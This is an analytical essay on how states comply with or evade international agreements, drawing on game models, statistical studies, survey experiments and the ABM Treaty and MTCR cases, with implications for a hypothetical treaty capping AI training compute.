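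Both schools cite the same success with oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954, states limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but captains could exceed the limit unseen. In 1978 states required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator some $20,000 a day. The newer rule also left little to reinterpret, since a tanker either has separate tanks or does not.

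### A worked game

A small repeated game makes the trade-off easier to see. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose two states have agreed to a limit. Each earns 3 a year while both comply. A state that evades the limit earns 5 a year until the other detects and punishes it, and 1 a year after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting compliance is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30, and permanent punishment is worth 10.

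Let *q* be the chance in any year that evasion leads to punishment, and *V* the value of a policy of evasion. The evader earns 5 this year. Next year it is either still evading, with probability 1 − *q*, or under punishment, with probability *q*:

*V* = 5 + 0.9 × [(1 − *q*)*V* + 10*q*]

Solving for *V* gives (5 + 9*q*) / (0.1 + 0.9*q*). Compliance is at least as good as evasion when *V* is at most 30, which requires *q* to be at least about 0.11. If evasion yields 9 a year instead of 5, *q* must be at least about 0.33.

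| Yearly chance of punishment (*q*) | Value of evasion paying 5 a year | Value of evasion paying 9 a year | Value of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 37.6 | 65.2 | 30 |
| 0.11 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 18 | 30 |

A gain of 9 represents a deeper agreement, in which each state gives up more by complying but should also benefit more. If compliance yielded 4 a year instead of 3, the threshold would be about 0.19, still well above 0.11. If compliance yielded 3, a state that could gain more than 21 from a single year of evasion would evade even if punishment were certain.

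Deterrence depends as much on a government's patience as on detection. A government with a discount factor of 0.5, perhaps because its ministers expect to lose the next election, is deterred from evasion that gains it 5 a year only if punishment is certain.

### What an excuse is worth

Other states punish conduct only if they notice it and then decide to act, so the chance of punishment, *q*, is the chance that they notice multiplied by the chance that they punish what they have noticed. A state can keep *q* low by breaching a limit in secret, which makes others less likely to notice, or by evading it with a plausible legal argument, which makes them less likely to punish what they notice.

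Suppose other states have a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret breach and a 90 per cent chance of punishing it if they do. Then *q*, the annual chance of punishment, is 0.27, and the breach is worth 21.7 to the government, less than the 30 it gets from compliance. Now suppose the government acts openly and offers a plausible reading of the text. Everyone notices, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that they punish it. Then *q* is 0.10 and evasion is worth 31.1, slightly more than compliance.

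Better monitoring would not change that result, because the other states already see everything. This limits what proposals to verify AI agreements could achieve by detection alone. Downs and colleagues cite a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?", which makes the point that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. A court that could reject the excuse could help more. If its rulings raised the chance of punishment from 10 to 20 per cent, evasion would be worth 24.3 and the government would do better to comply.

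An excuse works partly because other governments may believe it. Governments that do not believe it may doubt that others will join them in retaliating, and those that want to avoid a quarrel can cite it as a reason to do nothing. Chayes and Chayes find that violations a state can plausibly justify are fairly well tolerated in economic and environmental regimes, provided the regime's survival is not at risk.

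Evasion may also bring a smaller gain than breach, because the evading state has to keep its conduct within the wording of the agreement. If this reduced its yearly gain from 5 to 4.5, evasion would be worth 28.4, which is less than compliance. Small changes in the payoffs can therefore reverse the prediction.

Evasion partly fits both the managerial and enforcement schools. An evading state exploits ambiguity, which the managerial school treats as a cause of honest disagreement, but it does so out of the self-interest that the enforcement school emphasises. Clarifying the text is a managerial remedy, but it also makes punishment more likely because the state can no longer use ambiguity as an excuse.

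### Exceptions with a price

The temptation in the worked game is the same every year, but in practice it may jump after an election or a sudden rise in imports. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that cannot predict how hard their own industries will press them for protection. Their agreement contains an escape clause, which lets a government suspend its obligations temporarily if it accepts a penalty, such as compensating its trading partners. The government then returns to the agreement with its reputation intact.

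The same numbers can show why the size of the gain from breaking the limit matters. Suppose a crisis makes breaking the limit for one year worth 25, everyone will see the breach and punish it permanently, and crises are rare enough to ignore when valuing the future. Compliance is still worth 30. Breaking the limit is worth 25 now plus 9 over the years of punishment, or 34, so the agreement collapses.

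If using the escape clause carries a penalty of 10, the government earns 25, loses 10 and keeps future payoffs worth 27, for a total of 42. It therefore uses the clause and then returns to compliance. With a penalty of 20, the total is only 32, so the government breaks the agreement instead. With a penalty of 1, the clause is attractive even in an ordinary year, because 5 − 1 + 27 is 31. With these numbers, the penalty has to be between 2 and 18. If there is no penalty, both states use the clause every year and each earns 1, which is no better than having no agreement.

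A government that uses the escape clause pays voluntarily because doing so preserves the agreement, and the other side tolerates the lapse because it may need the clause later. For Rosendorff and Milner, the international institution mainly provides information by checking that a government has paid and telling the others.

A self-judging security exception is close to an escape clause with no penalty. The GATT's version requires neither compensation nor an end date, and neither does Article 2 of the invented Compute Treaty. The model predicts that states will overuse such exceptions, yet for decades governments mostly used the GATT's with restraint, perhaps because they feared that others would copy them. The Compute Treaty could add a formal deterrent by letting a party exceed the cap for a year if it disclosed the training run and accepted a lower cap the next year.

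Trade records fit the prediction that governments use less burdensome exceptions more often. Rosendorff and Milner cite figures showing that American industries filed an average of at most 11 escape-clause cases a year. Cases seeking duties against dumped or subsidised imports, which do not oblige the importing country to provide compensation, peaked at an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. A competing explanation is that industries filed the cases they were more likely to win. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments rejected escape-clause petitions because granting them was burdensome.

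Because the official escape clause was burdensome to use, governments also turned to voluntary export restraints like the one on Japanese steel. Under these side arrangements, exporters sold less at higher prices, while the importing country avoided both retaliation and the rule against discriminating between suppliers. The agreement that created the WTO banned such restraints. It also made the escape clause less burdensome by barring retaliation during the first three years of its use. In the formal model, a government can only comply, pay to use the exception, or defect. The history suggests that governments may also evade a rule when its official exception is too burdensome.

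Most arms control treaties allow withdrawal but do not let states suspend their obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands over weapons than over trade. But a government that does come under unexpected pressure has no lawful option between full compliance and withdrawal, so it may be more likely to reinterpret the treaty.

### Testing the assumptions

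The worked game assumes that each side can hurt the other equally. If the evader is a major power, its partners may be able to reduce its income only from 3 to 2.5 a year. The chance of punishment must then reach about 0.44, rather than the worked game's 0.11, to deter evasion that yields 5. If they can reduce its income only to 2.8, even certain punishment does not deter it. Rosendorff and Milner also model two identical countries. They expect a country that can absorb shocks easily to want an escape clause with a higher penalty for use than a country whose government gives in easily to special interests would want. They leave bargaining between unequal states to later research.

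The game also leaves out the harm that punishment does to the state that inflicts it. A country that suspends a trade agreement loses its own benefits too. If its income also falls from 3 to 1, it loses 18 in present value from permanent punishment, so it has a strong reason to accept an apology and resume the agreement. An evader that expects this will take the threat less seriously. During the Krasnoyarsk dispute, for example, the United States never seriously pursued withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Punishment is more credible when it does the punisher little harm, as when the United States threatened Japan with trade sanctions over whaling and Japan agreed to join a temporary moratorium.

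A government that invokes an exception knows better than its partners whether the domestic pressure is real. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) builds this private information into its model of the escape clause. Requiring a government to give something up when it invokes the exception helps, because a government under little pressure would lose by invoking it. Without that requirement, its partners could not infer from its use of the exception that the pressure is real.

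States are also not single decision-makers. Chayes and Chayes list the departments and agencies that shape an American negotiating position, each with its own aims. Some may want to keep a treaty while others look for ways around it. Domestic groups can hold a government to an agreement, and Xinyuan Dai has studied how they do so in regimes without formal enforcement.

Leaders may prefer weak penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that politicians expect to need the freedom to break trade rules when an industry offers enough support, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to permit it occasionally. Political pressure on leaders may also depend on the rules themselves, although Rosendorff and Milner assume it comes from outside. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* models this pressure and finds that treating it only as an outside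 shock misses important insights about the escape clause. An industry that knows an exception is available has more reason to lobby leaders to use it.

### Predictions that evidence can check

If the managerial school is right, violations should cluster among states with weak administrations and under vague rules, and should decline with help and time. The enforcement school, by contrast, predicts that capable states will break clear rules when the gain is large. Statistical studies can test for these patterns and for whether deeper agreements come with stronger enforcement, but selection effects make such comparisons difficult.

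Survey experiments can test whether a legal excuse reduces the public's wish to punish, which is part of the mechanism in the worked game. Case histories can show whether governments moved from breaching limits secretly to evading them openly when detection improved, and whether they responded to outside judges. They can also show how governments used exceptions they could invoke without giving anything up, and whether powerful states were treated more mildly for similar conduct.

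The payoffs in these models cannot be estimated from the available evidence. Downs and colleagues admit that researchers can hardly observe what states value, so nobody can say whether the critical chance of punishment for a real treaty is 11 per cent or 60. The models can predict which way behaviour should change when the gain, the excuse or the penalty changes, but not at what point a particular government will evade.

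## Statistical studies and survey experiments

Side arrangements are easier to count than most kinds of evasion because they usually leave a signed text. The closest quantitative study concerns the International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002 to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Court can try a citizen of a country that never joined if the crime took place on a member's territory. It has no police, so it depends on its members to arrest and surrender suspects. The United States has not joined, and from 2002 it asked member and non-member governments around the world to promise not to surrender Americans.

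### Promises not to surrender Americans

The American campaign relied on Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the Court. The article bars the Court from proceeding with a request for surrender that would make a state violate an international agreement requiring the consent of a "sending State". For example, if the Court asks a member to hand over an American security contractor, and the member has promised not to surrender Americans without American consent, the member can cite that promise. The Court must then get the United States to agree before it can proceed.

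Governments disagreed about which agreements and people Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute covers. Countries that host foreign troops usually have agreements about who may prosecute them. On a narrow reading, the article protects only agreements of that kind, and only people whom a government has officially sent abroad. The American drafts covered all American citizens, including tourists. In September 2002 the European Union concluded that a member of the International Criminal Court would violate its duties under the statute by signing the American draft. A government that signed could reply that the text of Article 98(2) allowed it.

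The United States also threatened to withhold military aid from Court members that had not signed. A 2002 law would cut off the aid from July 2003, but it exempted NATO members and several other close allies and let the president grant waivers. About 100 governments eventually signed.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examined why some governments signed and others refused. American power and the threat to military aid explain only part of the pattern. Many of the governments that refused emphasised the moral value of the Court, and states with a strong rule of law at home also emphasised the importance of keeping a commitment they had made. Kelley concludes that treaties both screen states, by attracting those already willing to comply, and constrain them after they join.

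The timing of the campaign helps her argument. Many members had joined before the United States made its request, so they could not have joined with their response in mind. However, a government that joined because it believed in the Court might have refused the American request even without a legal duty. Public explanations are also weak evidence of motive, since a government that resented American foreign policy for other reasons could still cite the Court's moral value.

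Secrecy makes the count of signatures less reliable. According to a press report that Kelley cites, Botswana admitted after days of denials that it had signed. If other governments hid their agreements successfully, a dataset would record them as having refused. Governments that care about their reputation for keeping commitments have the most reason to hide a signature, so the errors could make them look more faithful than they were.

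### Do treaties constrain states or select them?

Researchers have debated screening and constraint most thoroughly in studies of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. For example, a government short of dollars would break this promise by stopping a local company from buying dollars to pay a foreign supplier. Acceptance is voluntary, but a member cannot formally withdraw it.

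Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were much less likely to impose such restrictions. Her data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent for non-signatories (1,326 of 1,746). After she allowed for economic conditions and other measurable differences, signatories were still up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She argues that governments accept the obligation in order to convince markets that they will keep their economies open, and that going back on it would damage their reputations.

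A selection effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose 50 governments favour open markets and restrict payments in one year out of five, while another 50 distrust open markets and restrict payments in four years out of five. If only the first 50 sign, signatories will restrict payments 60 percentage points less often than non-signatories, even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. Researchers can correct for differences they can measure, such as growth or currency reserves, but they cannot directly measure how strongly a finance minister believes in open markets.

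von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to show that much of the change came before signature. Starting about four years before a country signed, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. In those years, future signatories behaved much like countries that had already signed. The IMF's own practice helps explain this, since it usually urged a member to remove its restrictions first and to accept Article VIII afterwards.

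Her statistical model tries to correct for the attitudes that nobody can measure. It has three equations:

- Tendency to sign = measured conditions + *u*
- A signatory's tendency to restrict = measured conditions + *s*
- A non-signatory's tendency to restrict = measured conditions + *n*

The terms *u*, *s* and *n* stand for everything the data leave out. If *u* and *s* are negatively correlated, the hidden factors that make a government more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict payments. In an ordinary regression, their influence would wrongly appear as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53. For non-signatories, the estimated correlation between *u* and *n* was −0.34, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

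She then compared an average non-signatory's predicted chance of restricting payments with its predicted chance if it had signed. For a country in the second year after its last restriction, she estimated the effect of signing at 13 percentage points, down from the 27 Simmons had found. She concluded that the legal commitment has little power to constrain states apart from the factors that lead them to sign.

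Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that she had changed several parts of the model at once and attributed the whole difference to selection. They re-estimated the effect in stages for a country in the second year after its last restriction.

| Model | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simmons's original type of model (logit) | 26 points |
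| The same model with a different statistical curve (probit) | 22 points |
| von Stein's model without the correction for selection | 16 points |
| von Stein's model with the correction | 13 points |

The correction accounts for only about a quarter of the fall from 26 to 13. Much of the rest comes from technical choices, especially how each model treats the time since a country last imposed restrictions. The final estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4 to 29 points, which is consistent with anything from no benefit to an effect as large as Simmons reported.

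Simmons and Hopkins also found a flaw in von Stein's method. The equation for signing included a variable equal to one in every year after a country signed and zero otherwise. Only signatories can have a value of one, so the variable already contains much of the information that the equation is supposed to predict. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999 per cent. Simmons and Hopkins argue that valid estimates do not exist under these conditions, even though some software will still produce numbers.

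They instead used matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that are similar on the measured variables, and found effects close to Simmons's original ones. Matching depends less on assumptions about the shape of the data, but it cannot balance unmeasured attitudes, which were von Stein's original concern.

The two sides also interpret the improvement before signature differently. Simmons and Hopkins argue that governments may remove restrictions because they plan to sign and want to be sure they can comply, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the improvement. Von Stein had already considered and doubted a similar explanation in her article. Behaviour got somewhat worse after the year of signature, which would be odd if governments were protecting a reputation. Long before they joined, future signatories also differed from countries that never signed.

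*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) used another form of matching and found that the effect of signing Article VIII depends on whether the government has since moved to the left or right. A treaty can only constrain a government that wants to do something else, so an average over all governments may hide the treaty's effect on the ones it could constrain.

The evidence in this dispute favors a modest treaty effect over no effect, but the raw gap of 50 points greatly overstates its size. A simple comparison between members and non-members of a weapons or AI treaty would probably mislead in the same way. If the only governments that joined the hypothetical Compute Treaty were those with no plans to train very large models, they would comply perfectly, but their compliance would provide almost no evidence about the cap's effect.

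### The average effect of treaties

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman describes in an article for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties quantitatively, and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

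Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. They also looked for features that drafters could change to make other treaties more effective, and only enforcement mechanisms showed potential, including for treaties on security, human rights and the environment. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers that enforcement could make such treaties more effective.

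This finding fits the enforcement school's argument that demanding agreements need penalties. However, states don't choose at random which treaties have enforcement mechanisms. They may agree to penalties only when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. They may also reserve penalties for agreements they expect others to break, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is. Selection effects therefore arise from the choice of treaty terms as well as the choice to join.

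A treaty can fail to achieve its aims without anyone evading it. Its members may have complied fully with duties that were too weak, lacked the money to carry them out, or broken the rules outright. A pooled average combines all these cases. The 224 studies also cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

Hoffman and colleagues also found evidence that effective treaties work through socialisation and shared norms more than through slower legal processes. If so, a state that follows only the letter of a treaty may be weakening what makes it effective. Their synthesis did not test that possibility.

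### Defending a violation at home

The worked game relies on the assumption that an excuse makes punishment less likely. Survey experiments have tested how well excuses work, first on a government's own public and then on people abroad.

In *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) tested how a government's response to an accusation affects its standing with its own public. In May 2020 they surveyed 2,529 people in the United States. Respondents read that an expert body had found a future American government in violation of an international agreement. The government had sent a prisoner to a country where he was then tortured, imposed tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules, or failed to destroy its chemical weapons.

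Some respondents read nothing about how the government replied. Others read that it had apologised or promised to follow the rules more closely. A third group read that it had fired a low-level official and blamed him for the violation. The rest read that the government had said American interests came before international law, or that the expert body had no authority to judge the United States.

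Every type of response raised support for the government compared with silence, but each did so by changing different beliefs. Apologies and renewed promises improved expectations about future compliance by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They reduced the share of people who thought another violation was likely from more than 60 per cent to 45 per cent. Attacking the rule or the expert body made people expect more violations, but it raised their belief that the government looked after its citizens by about 0.4 points. Blaming an official moderately improved all of these beliefs.

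In another version, the expert body investigated the accusation and found that the government had complied, which produced better results for the government than any of the responses. Morse and Pratt point out that people may have rewarded the government for being cleared after a false accusation, so the comparison may overstate the political value of compliance.

A government's choice of defence also depends on its supporters. Morse and Pratt scored respondents from 0 to 1 on how strongly they favoured using military force. Each extra point of belief that the government would obey the law was associated with a 6.9-point higher chance of voting for it among people at the bottom of the scale, but only a 1.7-point higher chance among those at the top. These are correlations, because Morse and Pratt could not randomly assign people's political values. They suggest that a leader with hawkish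 supporters loses little support by appearing to break the law.

The effects were similar for torture, tariffs and chemical weapons, which gives some reason to expect similar effects on other subjects. But the American government in the 2022 experiment never claimed that its conduct fitted the wording of the rule, so the experiment is better evidence of how leaders can survive a finding of breach than of how evasion works.

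Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on how much the public cares about international law. Chilton and Versteeg (2016) found that learning that torture violated international law did not change people's support for torture. In *Rulers or Rules?*, Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2020) ran experiments in the United States, Australia and India to test whether messages about international law could still change opinions when political leaders argued the other way. Morse and Pratt cite this work as evidence that international law can affect public support for admitting refugees.

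### Defending a violation abroad

Evading states also have to worry about what other countries will do. In September 2024, Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, asked about 2,800 Americans how they would respond to an unnamed foreign government accused of invading a neighbour or imprisoning its political opponents. They had run an earlier version of the survey in November 2023. Respondents said how much they supported four punishments, including public condemnation and economic sanctions, and Morse and Pratt combined the answers into one score.

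The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of three defences. In the invasion story, it denied involvement and blamed separatists, admitted the attack but called the rules on military force obsolete, or argued that an emergency justified defending itself against a country that harboured terrorists. Some respondents then read a reply from a United Nations (UN) expert body. A negative number in the table means less support for punishment than when the government declined to comment.

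| Defence | Effect among the American public | After a UN reply |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the facts | −0.16 | The effect disappeared |
| Attacking the rule | No statistically significant effect | No statistically significant change |
| Claiming special circumstances | −0.28 | The effect shrank but remained |

A fall of 0.16 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary. The claim of special circumstances had a larger effect, about one and a half times that of telling respondents whether the government had a history of obeying international law. When the government made that claim, the UN's reply raised support for punishment by 0.1, restoring only about a third of what the claim had removed.

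Morse and Pratt found that denials mainly reduced certainty about what had happened, while claims of special circumstances reduced outrage. This matches the worked game, in which better monitoring could deter secret breaches but not open evasion. Inspectors for the Compute Treaty might therefore disprove a false report about the size of a training run but do little about a government that invoked its essential security interests.

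Attacking the rule seems to be more useful at home than abroad. It raised respondents' support for their own government in the 2022 experiment, but did not significantly reduce respondents' wish to punish a foreign government in 2024. The comparison is indirect because the two surveys used different questions about different violations. The difference may still help explain why a government would denounce an international body in speeches to its voters while telling foreign diplomats that an exception applies.

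Governments decide on punishment, so officials' views matter more directly than the public's. In late 2024 Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 people who had worked in the foreign and defence ministries of nine countries, recruited through LinkedIn. Claims of special circumstances again reduced support for punishment, and a UN reply did not fully reverse the effect. Denials also appeared to reduce support, although the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance). Attacks on the rule again had no clear effect.

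Responses appeared to differ by region, but the sample was too small to confirm this. Among officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, support for punishment fell by 0.64, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, in response to claims of special circumstances. Officials from India, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines showed no significant response to those claims but were more receptive to denials.

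The officials were also far from representative. Morse and Pratt contacted about 22,000 people, of whom 2 per cent took part, and 56 per cent of the final sample were American. Most held middle-ranking posts, and nobody came from a Chinese or Russian ministry. The similarity between officials and the public gives the theory some support, but it is weak evidence of how a cabinet would respond when punishment meant losing trade or military cooperation.

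### What the data leave out

The studies cover few limits on advanced technology. Among the experiments, the chemical weapons story comes closest, but it describes a failure to destroy old weapons, which is easier to understand than a dispute over how to count training compute. Readers might accept a technical excuse more readily because they cannot judge it. They might also care too little to punish anyone. There is more research on nuclear weapons, including *Signing Away the Bomb* (Kaplow 2022), a book on the non-proliferation regime, whose success Kaplow calls surprising.

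Major powers are too few for most statistical methods. Suppose five of them join an agreement and three evade it. Even if the five were a random sample from a large group of similar states, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of evasion would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. Observing the five for 30 years would produce 150 observations but would not solve the problem, because a government's conduct this year closely resembles its conduct last year. Major powers also watch and imitate one another, so their decisions are not independent.

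Large datasets mostly cover smaller states. The Article VIII data include countries that depended on IMF loans and foreign investors, and such countries have more reason to protect their reputation than the United States or China does. An average effect across 133 countries could be accurate but still poorly predict the behavior of the two or three governments that matter most for a technology limit.

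The false positives that Buzas describes are the most serious problem for a study of evasion, and they can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose 70 of 100 states serve a treaty's purpose, 20 obey its wording but evade its purpose, and 10 break its wording. A dataset based only on the wording will show 90 per cent compliance. If better inspections then lead eight of the ten violators to switch to evasion, measured compliance will rise to 98 per cent, although still only 70 states serve the treaty's purpose. A researcher using the dataset would wrongly conclude that inspections had made the treaty work better.

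The Article VIII data may contain errors of this kind. The IMF's rules let members control movements of capital, such as investments, but do not let them use those controls to restrict payments for current transactions. A government could delay payments for imports and call the measure a capital control. Whether this counted as a restriction would depend on how closely someone examined the measure, and a government that wanted to appear compliant would have good reason to make it hard to examine.

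Some measures of compliance are further removed from a state's own conduct. Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, use votes on 188 UN General Assembly resolutions about violations of international law, counting a vote for a resolution as a sign of compliance and a vote against it as a sign of non-compliance. These votes show which states are willing to condemn a violator, but a government can condemn another country's violation while evading a different rule itself.

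Researchers could improve the data by recording separately whether each state followed a rule's wording and whether it served the rule's purpose. Both entries would still be disputable, and a later judgment could change them, as the 2014 ruling did for Japan's research whaling.

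## Case histories: reinterpreting a rule alone

When a government reinterprets a rule on its own, it signs no document that researchers can count, so most of the evidence comes from the records of particular disputes. The United States has reinterpreted both a binding treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and a political commitment, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) guidelines. It dropped its new reading of the ABM Treaty after eight years but has widened its new reading of the MTCR guidelines.

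### Two readings of the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, partly because a good missile defence on one side would push the other to build more missiles. Article I banned either side from defending its whole country. According to NTI, a research organisation, Article III allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each.

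Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited developing, testing or deploying ABM systems and components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1972 the components were interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), the parties would discuss and agree specific limits on any ABM systems created later that were "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

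On the narrow reading, Article V covers every technology. A party may test an anti-missile laser at a fixed site on a test range, but not in space. It may not deploy the laser anywhere until both sides agree on limits. On the broad reading, Article V covers only the technologies of 1972. A party may then test the laser in space too, and Agreed Statement D restricts only its deployment.

President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to find out whether new technologies could protect the United States from missile attack. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of new concepts and ruled out only their deployment.

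Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the next day. His *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* pointed out that the administration had until then told Congress and American allies that Article V covered new technologies. He considered the law ambiguous. Both governments accepted that "create" could include research, development and testing, but American lawyers disagreed about whether Article V limited that permission.

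The negotiating record gave the broad reading some support. Nitze found that the American side had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviet side had resisted and reluctantly accepted only a limit on deployment. Senator Pete Wilson, who spent six hours reading the secret record, argued that American negotiators had tried and failed to get the narrow reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, disagreed. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Interpreting the ABM Treaty* summarises his view that the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had ignored the distinction between two subjects of negotiation. If Nunn was right, Soviet resistance on one subject is weak evidence of the Soviet position on the other.

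The ratification record favoured the narrow reading. Sofaer defended the broad reading in a study for Congress but acknowledged that some Nixon administration officials had implied to the Senate that the narrow one was correct. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that both governments had followed the narrow reading for 15 years. Under the Vienna Convention, such shared practice counts for more than drafting history. By 1985 the Soviet Union was also insisting on the limits it had supposedly refused in 1972. The narrow reading therefore had the better legal case, though the broad one was not absurd.

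Officials also seem to have looked for more room under the treaty because they expected to need it. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that the new interpretation "came to light" while officials were examining the treaty's limits on SDI research. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Reagan's later explanation at a press conference that the narrow reading could set SDI back. This motive fits Buzas's idea of evasion better than it fits honest disagreement, though it doesn't make the officials' reading wrong.

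### Allies, the Senate and the return to the narrow reading

Within days, Reagan issued a directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 11 October 1985), that kept SDI within the narrow reading of the treaty for as long as the programme received the support it needed. He called the broad reading fully justified, and accepted that keeping to the narrow one made the research slower, more expensive and less certain.

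Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the broad reading would gut the treaty, and many European NATO members also opposed that reading. Secretary of State George Shultz responded to the NATO criticism by announcing that the United States would keep to the narrow reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*.

Holding back also gave up little at first, because Nitze had advised that the planned five-year, $26 billion research programme fitted within the traditional reading. The administration would be starting a quarrel over freedom it did not yet need. Nitze also saw a risk to the American complaint about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government defended the radar by relying only on the words of Agreed Statement F, which exempted radars that track objects in space, while the American complaint depended on reading those words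 in light of the whole treaty. If the United States read Agreed Statement D in isolation, it would be endorsing the Soviet method.

At a later meeting, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger asked Reagan to go further, restructuring SDI immediately around the broad reading and deploying a first phase as soon as possible, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*.

In March 1987 Nunn attacked the broad reading in the Senate, relying heavily on the ratification record. The Senate had consented to the treaty based on what officials told it, and that consent would mean little if a president could later adopt another meaning alone. Congress then limited SDI spending to tests that fitted the narrow reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it attached a condition that a president needs the Senate's consent or Congress's approval to change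 a shared understanding of a treaty.

The broad reading also had supporters. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* summarizes a study by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that supported it. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the broad reading was legally correct and would make the research faster and more cost-effective.

Even the narrow reading permitted a lot. In a second *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, Nitze described the Delta 180 test, an interception in orbit that the Pentagon had designed to comply with that reading. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, another veteran of the 1972 negotiations, agreed that the central issue was what counted as a "component". Nitze had discussed one solution with the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov. The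 two governments would list the new technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, and set a level of capability above which each device counted as a component. The treaty already set such a threshold for radars, based on their power and antenna size. Numerical thresholds would have left both governments less room for reinterpretation than the word "component" did.

The Clinton administration ended the dispute in July 1993, when the acting head of its arms control agency wrote to the Senate that the narrow reading was correct, whatever technology a system used (Malamud, 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). The administration also dropped its predecessor's proposed treaty amendments, which would have allowed five or six sites and hundreds more interceptors. According to the Clinton Administration's *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater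 Ballistic Missile Defenses*, the administration still wanted more freedom to build defences against shorter-range missiles, but sought it through an agreed line between those defences and the ones the treaty limited.

The broad reading of the ABM Treaty was official policy under Reagan and his successor, but it was mostly a claim about what the United States was allowed to do. The Reagan administration argued for the broad reading while keeping its tests within the narrow one, so it was mostly preparing to evade the treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

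### Drones under the missile guidelines

Missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres belong to the MTCR's Category I. A presumption of denial applies to their export whatever the buyer's purpose, and members should approve it only on "rare occasions". Members decide case by case on the less sensitive items in Category II.

The payload and range thresholds come from a 1983 Pentagon working group. Tom Karako's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (CSIS, 2025) reproduces an account of how the group chose them. A staff member at an American weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range threshold on the Korean peninsula, the most compact theatre where it expected such missiles to spread. Neither threshold had anything to do with surveillance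 drones, but large drones such as the American Reaper exceed both.

The United States first tried to change the rule with its partners, presenting a paper at the members' annual meeting in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain maximum speed into Category II. The proposal included a method for measuring that speed and a definition of "cruise missile" that would keep cruise missiles under the stricter rule. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites State Department official Christopher Ford as saying that the United States had repeatedly adjusted the proposal to meet its partners' concerns. The members did not reach the necessary consensus.

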